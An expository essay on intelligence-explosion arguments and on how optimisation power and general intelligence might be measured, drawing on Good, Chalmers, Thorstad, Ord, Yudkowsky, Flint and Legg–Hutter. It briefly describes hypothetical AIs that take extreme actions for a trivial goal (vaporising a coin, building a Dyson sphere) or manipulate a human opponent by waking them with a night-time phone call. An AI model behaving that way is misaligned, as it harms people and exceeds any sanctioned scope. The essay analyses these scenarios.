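# Optimisation power, general intelligence and narrow skills: which quantity will grow rapidly in AI

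## The intelligence explosion claim and the quantity it is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems design their own successors and each successor is better at this than the last. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, and it has since moved closer to practice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk of giving AI systems more of the work of designing the next ones. Most writers say that the quantity that would grow is general intelligence, but the clearest records of very fast growth in AI come from single skills.

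For example, a program for simulated air combat went from novice to better than an expert in nine months, while its ability at everything else stayed at zero. In November 2019, the programs entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, struggled simply to fly a simulated F-16. Nine months later one of them, Falco, beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to nil, as Aviation Week reported in *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) lists the four controls such a program has: aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. A system with only those outputs cannot move a chess piece or write a sentence.

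### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the original case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the central passage and spells out its steps. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than any human being. Human beings designed the machine, so it is no better than the best machine they can design. It can therefore design a machine better than itself. The new machine can do the same, and the process repeats. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge (1993) includes in *Technological Singularity*.

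The word "all" brings breadth into Good's argument. He supposes that the machine is better than people at every activity, including design, but the loop requires only that it be good at design. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines and at nothing else could also build a better designer. A machine with superhuman ability at many other activities, but no ability at design, would not start the loop.

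The intelligence explosion claim does not apply to the air combat programs. Pope and colleagues' program improved partly by training against earlier versions of itself, but its developers wrote the reward functions (the formulas that scored its flying during training), with advice from fighter pilots, and revised them after watching the results. Getting better at flying did not make the program better at writing reward functions.

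Good's conclusion that human intelligence "would be left far behind" again depends on breadth. If each machine in the chain is better than its predecessor only at designing machines, it follows only that people fall far behind in machine design. To reach Good's conclusion, one must also assume either that each successor is better in every area or that a superb designer will eventually build a machine that is.

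Good's argument also leaves open how much better each machine is than the last. Chalmers fills this gap with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers that the thesis might fail because a 10 per cent gain in one generation might yield only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series would be more intelligent than its designer, as Good's argument requires, but the series would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

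To support the thesis, Chalmers points to Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this conflates design capacity with general intelligence. In his view, plenty of people alive at the time surpassed Turing in general intelligence but could not have come close to him in designing a computer. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the example is about design capacity, and a defender of the intelligence explosion has to show, among other things, that design capacity rises with general intelligence.

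### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Thorstad follows earlier writers in dividing the intelligence explosion claim into three parts. Anyone who makes the claim must name a quantity, assert that its growth will accelerate, and assert that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. After that discontinuity, the human future would depend largely on how people interact with artificial agents.

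Thorstad takes the claim to be about growth in general intelligence, which he considers the natural reading of Good. He acknowledges that some philosophers doubt whether the notion is coherent, but he grants it for the sake of argument because his own doubts are about whether such growth could last in the face of diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits.

General intelligence here means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow capability means performance on one kind of task, such as air combat or chess, regardless of what else the system can do. A general system therefore has many narrow capabilities, and one can measure how well it plays chess without learning how well it flies. If the definition of general intelligence left out unfamiliar environments, it would include a hundred specialised programs joined by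 a switch that picks the right one for each task, even though they could not handle a new kind of task.

The supposed break in history also limits what the quantity can be. Thorstad reports that most advocates envisage machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and Chalmers describes machines at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The events these writers have in mind include the uploading of human minds into computers and the extinction of humanity. No level of skill at dogfighting would be enough for either. Both would take research, planning and action in many domains, by one system or by several together. So a defender who retreats to a narrow quantity because its fast growth is easier to demonstrate needs to explain how that growth brings about the wide effects.

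### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The strength of the claim depends on the shape of the growth curve. Ord writes *A* for a measure of an AI system's capability and begins with a standard equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*. The left side is the speed at which *A* grows, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *r* sets how strongly the present level of capability feeds back into its own growth. With *r* = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear, so *A* rises by the same amount every year. With *r* = 1, the speed is proportional to the level and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. With *r* above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

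Ord illustrates the last case with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. The hyperbolic column below gives values from a smooth curve through those doublings (*r* = 2). All three curves start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

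| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

After one year the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three, so a short run of early data does little to help distinguish their shapes.

Whether a curve "accelerates" depends on how one measures growth. Absolute growth is the amount added, and relative growth, which is what people usually mean by a growth rate, is the percentage added. The linear column adds 1 in each two-year period, so its absolute growth is constant while its relative growth falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The exponential column adds 1 and then 2, so its absolute growth accelerates while its relative growth stays at 100 per cent. The hyperbolic column accelerates on both measures.

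Thorstad calculates that exponential growth at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, and that even a doubling every two years takes twenty years to do so. The best-known model of an intelligence explosion, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), produces hyperbolic growth instead. By Thorstad's account of that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. People who use such models think the models could fit well over some important period and then fail.

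How far a growth trend continues before it fails matters a good deal. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that extended the hyperbolic trend to an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

How AI capability will grow is still unsettled, partly because the best-measured quantity is an input to it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that "effective compute", the stock of computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The report multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds down. This trend is compatible with several growth paths for capability. If each equal step in capability needs exponentially more compute,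 capability will grow only linearly. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially, and if AI systems also speed up AI research, the growth could be hyperbolic.

### Two meanings of "optimization power"

Another candidate for the growing quantity is called "optimization power", but two of the most influential writers in this literature use the phrase to mean different things.

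In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" to mean how improbably good an outcome is. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the number of times one must halve the whole set to get down to that fraction. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits.

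Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the quality-weighted work that goes into improving an AI system. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by "recalcitrance", the amount of work needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

The air combat program has considerable optimisation power in Yudkowsky's sense, at least within its simulator, because random movements of the controls would very rarely leave the aircraft behind its opponent with its nose on the target. In Bostrom's sense, the optimisation power is the work of the engineers and pilots who improved the program, and the program's flying skill adds nothing to it. Putting Yudkowsky's quantity into Bostrom's equation would wrongly imply that a better pilot must improve itself faster.

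From here on, "optimisation power" therefore has Yudkowsky's meaning, and "design effort" refers to Bostrom's quantity. The two overlap in one case, when an AI system uses its optimisation power to produce better AI systems.

Yudkowsky himself defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires both breadth and efficient use of resources, so he did not take bits in one domain to be a measure of it. When a commenter observed that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, he replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in an arbitrary domain.

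### Which quantity might grow

One possibility is that general intelligence itself will grow rapidly. Each generation of systems would then be better at nearly everything, including unfamiliar tasks, because most tasks rely on the ability being improved. Scores on very different tests should therefore rise together, and training on one kind of task should often help with others.

Alternatively, only particular skills may grow like this. As with air combat, people would choose a task, find a way to score it and push performance past the human level, while other abilities stayed roughly where they were. Ord points out that a measure of progress in one domain could go to infinity at a finite date without a broader measure doing so; that date would be when the domain's problems were effectively solved. His reason for taking this possibility seriously is that much recent progress has relied on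 training with rewards that a computer can verify, and performance may level off in domains where no such check exists.

The remaining answer is that a single skill, AI research, is enough to drive the rest. The argument for it comes from Chalmers, whose version of the explosion does not rely on the notion of intelligence. He supposes that there is a capacity *G*, which might be programming ability, such that increases in *G* bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with *G*, and that we can create systems with more *G* than we have ourselves. Then *G* explodes unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. People usually care about some other capacity *H*, such as the ability to do science or to wage war. *H* explodes too if any given level of it becomes reachable at some high enough level of *G*, even if the two do not rise in step.

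Chalmers notes that *G* and *H* can belong to different systems, as long as *G* goes with the capacity to create systems that have *H*. An AI researcher that could not fly an aircraft might still build excellent pilots, as the engineers at the AlphaDogfight Trials did. This is a weaker assumption than Good's, which is that one machine surpasses people at everything. But it requires a link between skill at AI research and the other abilities, and it requires that skill at AI research can improve much faster than general intelligence. Chalmers regards the strength of the correlations between capacities as an open question, though he suspects that enough of them hold to make any explosion an interesting one.

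## How optimisation power is defined and calculated

Calculating optimisation power in Yudkowsky's sense requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting those outcomes. The calculation leaves out how the agent reached the outcome, and several objections to the measure are based on that omission.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation starts by ranking the outcomes and counting those at least as good as the one achieved, including that one. If this count is *k* out of *N* outcomes, the score is −log₂(*k*/*N*) bits, which is higher when fewer outcomes are at least as good.

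Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and an agent achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good, so the score is 2 bits. This table shows the score for each rank, calculated the same way.

| Rank of the outcome | Fraction at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
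| 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 8 (worst) | 8/8 | 0 |

A pilot who makes ten decisions in a row, each between two options, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible manoeuvres. Finding the best one scores 10 bits, and finding any of the best 32 scores at least 5.

An agent that chooses at random among the eight outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average, which is the mean of the last column. As the number of outcomes grows, this average rises towards 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, because the fraction of outcomes at least as good as a random one is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −log₂ of such a number averages 1.44. With many outcomes, a random agent scores at least 1 bit half the time and at least 10 bits about once in 1,024 attempts, so a single score of 2 or 3 bits is weak evidence of skill.

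Scores for independent tasks add up. If a pilot lands in the best quarter of outcomes in one fight (2 bits) and the best eighth in another (3 bits), the chance of doing at least as well in both is 1/32, which is 5 bits. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a machine that solves the same puzzle twice therefore scores twice as much as one that solves it once, though it is no better at solving puzzles. The commenter proposed calling the total the machine's "pressure" and using "power" for its expected score on one attempt. Comparing systems requires the expected score on one attempt.

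### Entropy and unknown goals

Bits are also the unit of entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty. If *N* states are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one holds is log₂*N* bits. If an agent reliably forces the world into one of the best *k* states, the remaining uncertainty is log₂*k* bits. The optimisation power is the difference, log₂(*N*/*k*) bits.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a switch whose position will either save or destroy the world. Nobody knows the position, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who forces the switch into the right position removes that bit. By the second law of thermodynamics, the bit of entropy has to go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The person cares about the switch but not the photon, so the world has improved by their preferences even though its total entropy has not fallen. Optimisation is possible only because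 preferences concern some features of the world much more than others.

Optimisation power is only partly like entropy. Suppose an agent with eight possible outcomes has a 50% chance of getting the best one (3 bits) and a 50% chance of getting the fourth best (1 bit). Its average score is 2 bits. Entropy would also include 1 bit for the uncertainty about which of the two will occur. The total of 3 bits would equal the score for getting the best outcome with certainty, even though an agent should not get credit for uncertainty about the result.

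The calculation also assumes that one knows what the agent wants. Almost any outcome looks impressive if someone supposes afterwards that the agent wanted exactly that. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, and one supposes that a hidden mind wanted that string, the outcome scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about preferences must shorten the description of what one observes. Specifying this preference takes about 30 bits, as many as writing down the string, so the claim gains nothing. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he adds that an observer should start by assigning a very low probability to claims of complicated preferences, such as the claim that a lottery "wanted" six particular numbers to win on a particular day.

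An observer of the air combat program could watch a few fights and infer that it prefers to finish behind its opponent with its nose on the target, then watch a few more to see how reliably it gets there. If the observer can then predict the results of later fights but not the individual control movements, describing the program as an optimiser is useful. Describing a coin that always lands heads this way is not useful, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete prediction.

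One commenter pointed out that judging whether an optimiser is at work also requires knowing how probable the outcome would be if one were present. Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimiser because chance alone would rarely produce it. But if we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times.

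### Effort and the number of tries

An agent can get a high score by trying many options and keeping the best. When there are very many options, the best of *n* random tries scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/ln 2 bits on average.

| Random tries | Average bits for the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 |

Once *n* is large, doubling the number of tries adds about 1 bit. A pilot who sees the best of 1,024 manoeuvres at a glance and a program that tests all of them in a simulator both score 10 bits. For this reason, a commenter complained that the measure doesn't include the number of tries and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem.

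A reply under *How to measure optimisation power* is that the score already reflects the time a program spends searching. If a program is still testing manoeuvres when its opponent opens fire, it gets a bad outcome and a low score. This works for scoring a particular program on particular hardware with a deadline, but not for scoring the search method itself, because the same exhaustive search will score differently with ten minutes than with ten years.

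Yudkowsky's own remedy was to define intelligence as the bits divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, and suggested using a production function, which relates output to each of several inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. The table above supports him, because gaining 40 more bits by blind trial would take about a trillion times as many tries, while the second mind needed only twice the resources.

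He was left with a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He could rank human engineers above evolution, for example, because he believed that with the 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments evolution had, they would make products far superior to living things. But the ordering does not settle cases in which one system uses more memory and the other more time.

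Measuring bits per second does not solve the problem either. In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the essay, Richard Kennaway considered this measure but noted that the rate would be proportional to processor speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

More recent work often counts a single resource. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts tests of hypotheses. In its model, every test takes the same time, and intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next. A parameter β runs from 0, for random choice, to 1, for an agent that always picks the best hypothesis available. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are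 productive, the chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)*r*.

If *r* = 1 per cent, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive hypothesis 90.1 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0.3 does so 30.7 per cent of the time. The first waits about a third as long for its next success, and its advantage never exceeds threefold (0.9/0.3), however rare productive hypotheses become. Both agents end up with an outcome that random choice would reach once in a hundred tries, so both score 6.6 bits. They differ only in the number of tests they need, which the bit score does not include.

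### Easy tasks with very high scores

Even when two agents use the same resources, a rare outcome may be easy to reach. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared two tasks, each of which asks for a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s. Two strings out of 2^10,000,000 give a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second task, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower. But a few lines of code solve the first task, and the second is much harder. (Yudkowsky's reply refers to "alternating" bits. The solutions would then be 0101… and 1010…, and the score would be the same.)

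Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program that solves it. For a searcher who submits random strings and hears only "yes" or "no", it is the harder of the two. He suggested instead measuring a task's difficulty by how hard it is to find a program that solves it.

Another commenter answered that the comparison changes if the tester gives a graded score. A searcher who learns how many neighbouring pairs match can fix the string one position at a time, in about ten million tests. No comparable method exists for songs. A graded score seems to describe most practical problems better, since partial success in them gives some guidance. The structure of the problem then matters at least as much as the number of solutions, and the bit score does not measure it.

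The score also depends on how many bad outcomes one chooses to count. Suppose a program has to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. It scores 33 bits if the printer can print any of 10¹⁰ numbers, and 66 bits if the printer can print any of 10²⁰.

In Yudkowsky's view, even a simple program can be powerful. He described a program that provably plays perfect draughts from the standard starting position as the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, though not necessarily the most efficient. A system can therefore have the highest possible optimisation power in one domain and no ability outside it.

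The opposite problem arises when the goal is too simple to earn a high score. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star, to power continuing checks that the coin is gone. The goal distinguishes only two outcomes, each with a probability of one half, so the AI scores at most 1 bit.

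Yudkowsky gives two partial answers in his essay and replies. First, he allows measuring a device by how well it serves a goal, as when people call a Toyota Corolla optimised although they do not value it for itself. By that standard, the Dyson sphere is a very improbable arrangement of matter. Second, he thought it more natural to speak of optimised performance on several problems than on one. Giving the same AI a range of goals would reveal abilities that the coin goal conceals. But both answers go beyond the original score, which measures one outcome under one set of preferences.

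### Passwords, wealth and power

Resources can raise the score without any change in the agent's mind. A commenter described a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can now achieve far more than Einstein could, but nobody would call the fool more intelligent. If the password is a random string of twelve letters and digits, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, so finding it by chance would count as about 71 bits of optimisation. Being told the password adds those bits to the fool's score without any search.

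Inherited wealth has the same effect, and a lack of means has the opposite effect. Another commenter imagined a very intelligent AI on a computer with sensors but no way to affect anything outside. Because the AI can't influence what happens, its score is no better than chance.

Yudkowsky's requirement that intelligence be efficient separates it from means such as a password, money or working limbs. A person who loses the use of their limbs becomes less powerful, and if they still get what they want, they must be very intelligent. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires putting a value on each of these means, which raises the same difficulty as dividing by resources.

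The objection also applies to general intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, the rulers of the most powerful states appear to be the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin would rank among the most intelligent in history. Few people who worry about superintelligent machines mean that kind of ability. One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract ideas, but the people most skilled in this way rarely govern. A president's power comes largely from the millions of people who accept the office's authority and cooperate with it. Games such as Go give both players the same resources, so they make strategic reasoning look more decisive than it usually is in politics.

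Intelligence could contribute a great deal to power even if the most powerful person is not the most intelligent, because ambition, charisma and willingness to take risks also help people to reach high office. Someone of very low intelligence would be unlikely to get there. The link between intelligence and power may also be stronger for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many engineers like him.

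A definition of general intelligence that includes unfamiliar environments partly answers the objection. A president who had to achieve goals in a foreign country, without the office or staff, would lose most of the advantages of the position but keep those that came from ability. Similarly, an AI system that becomes much better at programming does not automatically gain legal authority or public trust. Predicting its effects on the world requires knowing both how intelligent it is and what resources it will control.

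### Default outcomes and utility functions

The first fix is to replace the plain count of outcomes with probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) starts from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The optimisation power of an outcome is −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least that well. A score of 2 bits means there was a one in four chance of doing at least that well under the default distribution. The optimisation power of an action is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each outcome given the action.

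This deals with part of the password problem. If the default is a person who already has the password and acts at random, the fool gets no credit for knowing it. One can compare the fool with Einstein by measuring each against a random agent who has the same possessions.

A suitable default can also make the score reflect how demanding a task is. In air combat, a natural default is to move the controls at random. Suppose this produces a certain winning position once in a million fights, while a competent pilot reaches it once in four. The same win scores about 20 bits against the random default and 2 bits against the competent pilot. Yudkowsky had noticed that people judge machines in a similar way. They take solutions that are obvious to a human as the default, so a program that does much better than chance but worse than a person seems stupid to them.

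The choice of default is hard to justify outside a game. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the correct default is almost the whole problem of defining what makes a task hard. For a president, the default would have to describe how the country would be without that president's choices, and historians disagree about such counterfactuals.

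Another commenter objected that an observer who knew everything about an agent would never be surprised by it, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the relevant surprise is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser. That question is coherent, but answering it requires imagining the world without the agent and with everything else unchanged, and it is often unclear what counts as part of the agent.

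The second repair is meant to account for how much better one outcome is than another. A measure based only on ranking leaves this out, so it can give a worse action the higher score. Suppose three outcomes, with values of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and a score of log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes has an expected value of only 2, but its score is half of log₂3, or 0.79 bits.

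The obvious remedy is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers gambles with a higher average utility. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them or multiplying them all by 5 leaves every preference unchanged, so neither should affect a measure of optimisation.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries one version that meets this requirement. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome's, then calculates the fraction of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome with no chance of occurring should not affect the score, but under this formula it can. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 99 and 100, the best one scores 0.99 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises that score to 1.58 bits. *Towards Measures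 of Optimisation* describes the effect as a fall towards zero, but by this formula the score moves towards the original ranking-based value.

It also examines an idea from the researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising utility can be restated as minimising description length. If each outcome has a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, the number of bits needed to describe an outcome falls by one for every extra unit of utility. This expresses optimisation in bits, but only by renaming units of utility as bits, so multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplies the number of bits gained by ten.

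A mathematical result explains why such attempts keep leading back to expected utility. Suppose a measure compares the outcomes of an action with the default, and suppose it meets six conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the measure only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
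- The measure is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- The score for a random mixture of two actions is the corresponding average of their scores.

The last condition requires the measure to be an average of scores for individual outcomes. The fifth requires these scores to rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do, so they can differ from the utilities only in their zero and their unit. The fourth sets the zero at the default. The measure must therefore be the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by some unit, such as the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. A clever choice of unit might still be informative, but the result suggests that no measure meeting these conditions is a separate quantity from expected utility.

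Dropping one of the conditions avoids this problem. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, proposed a measure that drops the last one. It is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility as high as the action's. The size of the change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In the coin example, the default chance of success is one half. Under this measure, raising it to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, raising it to 99 per cent scores 2.3 bits, and raising it to 99.9999 per cent scores about 9 bits. The AI's elaborate precautions therefore add substantially to its score, whereas they added almost nothing under Yudkowsky's measure because the average score could never exceed 1 bit. But the new measure still requires a default distribution, and now also a utility function.

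There is no agreement on whether utilities belong in the definition. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that optimisation is just movement up an ordering, and that only agents need utilities, because they must choose between gambles. Natural selection, for instance, raises fitness without choosing between gambles. *Order-theoretic optimization* seeks a definition based on orderings. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that there is not yet an accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

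### Optimisation as robustness

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks at how a system behaves over time instead of how improbable its final state is. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It begins with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, the program corrects the new number and still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result. Similarly, if someone removes a wall overnight, a team of builders replaces it in the morning. By contrast, if someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are in motion, they all come to rest in different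 places, and nothing brings them back to the earlier arrangement.

The definition avoids a problem with measures based on improbability. The researcher Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it keeps water molecules in a small set of positions, all inside the bottle. Flint replies that the water starts in that set and merely stays there, and nothing returns a molecule that gets out.

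Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that one cannot always single out the part of such a system that does the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, but it cannot be divided into an optimiser and a thing being optimised. Flint's approach avoids having to remove the agent from the world to define a default, but it makes it harder to compare agents, which forecasts about AI need to do.

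Flint does not offer a single number to replace the bits, but one can ask in how many ways, and how strongly, a system can be disturbed and still reach its target. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier across its path. Adding a robot that aims to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. But the robot also creates new weaknesses, since a small change to its memory could disable it.

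A small change to the memory could also give the robot a different goal, such as taking the ball to the highest point. Flint calls this property retargetability. The ball and valley alone do not have it, because no microscopic change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Retargetability is closer to general intelligence than a score for one outcome, because it concerns what a system can do under more than one goal. But a robot that can take a ball to any point in one valley may still be unable to do anything else.

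## How generality across tasks is measured

Measuring generality requires choosing a set of tasks and deciding how much each should count. Theorists have proposed several ways to do this, but critics doubt that any of them gives a single scale for ranking all minds.

### Cross-domain optimisation

In an essay of 28 October 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, where the domains include ones for which nobody prepared the system. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later repost, one can divide optimisation power by the optimisation that had already gone into the system, instead of by the resources used.

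Yudkowsky explains breadth by comparing people with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours, yet people learn far more kinds of things, including special relativity and how to build skyscrapers, which evolution did not specifically equip them for. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains have a set of features, missing from chimpanzee brains, that together allow people to learn new domains. He distinguishes this from the general factor in IQ scores, which concerns differences among people.

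The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that one kind of brain can be much more general than another. It does not require a list of domains or weights, because people outperform chimpanzees in nearly every domain that might be listed. It does not help determine which of two AI systems is more general when one is better at programming and the other at driving.

Breadth in Yudkowsky's sense also includes combining domains. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, steers towards winning positions only by choosing legal moves. A general system with the same goal might work out that its opponent is a person, that people play worse when tired, and that a phone call at night would wake the opponent. This plan requires knowledge of both people and telephones, and testing each domain separately could miss the ability to connect them.

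### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part mathematically to produce a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. They also require that the total reward in any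 environment never exceed 1, which keeps the sums finite and avoids a separate rule about how much to value later rewards.

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider preferring the simpler pattern part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it on average.

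The complexity of an environment is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent *π* is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ*, *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of an environment, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in it.

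Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and air combat is the most complex. A specialist earns the full reward in air combat and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.4 in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzle | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second puzzle | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |
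| Air combat | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | 0.35 |

The generalist scores almost three times as much, although it would lose to the specialist in the air. Legg and Hutter make the same argument about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They compare it with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This program scores higher than Deep Blue because it gains a little in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue gains a lot in one fairly complex environment.

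The weights are higher for tasks with short descriptions, which are not necessarily easy. Go, for example, has short rules but is very hard to play well. A very complex environment could also be easy, if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

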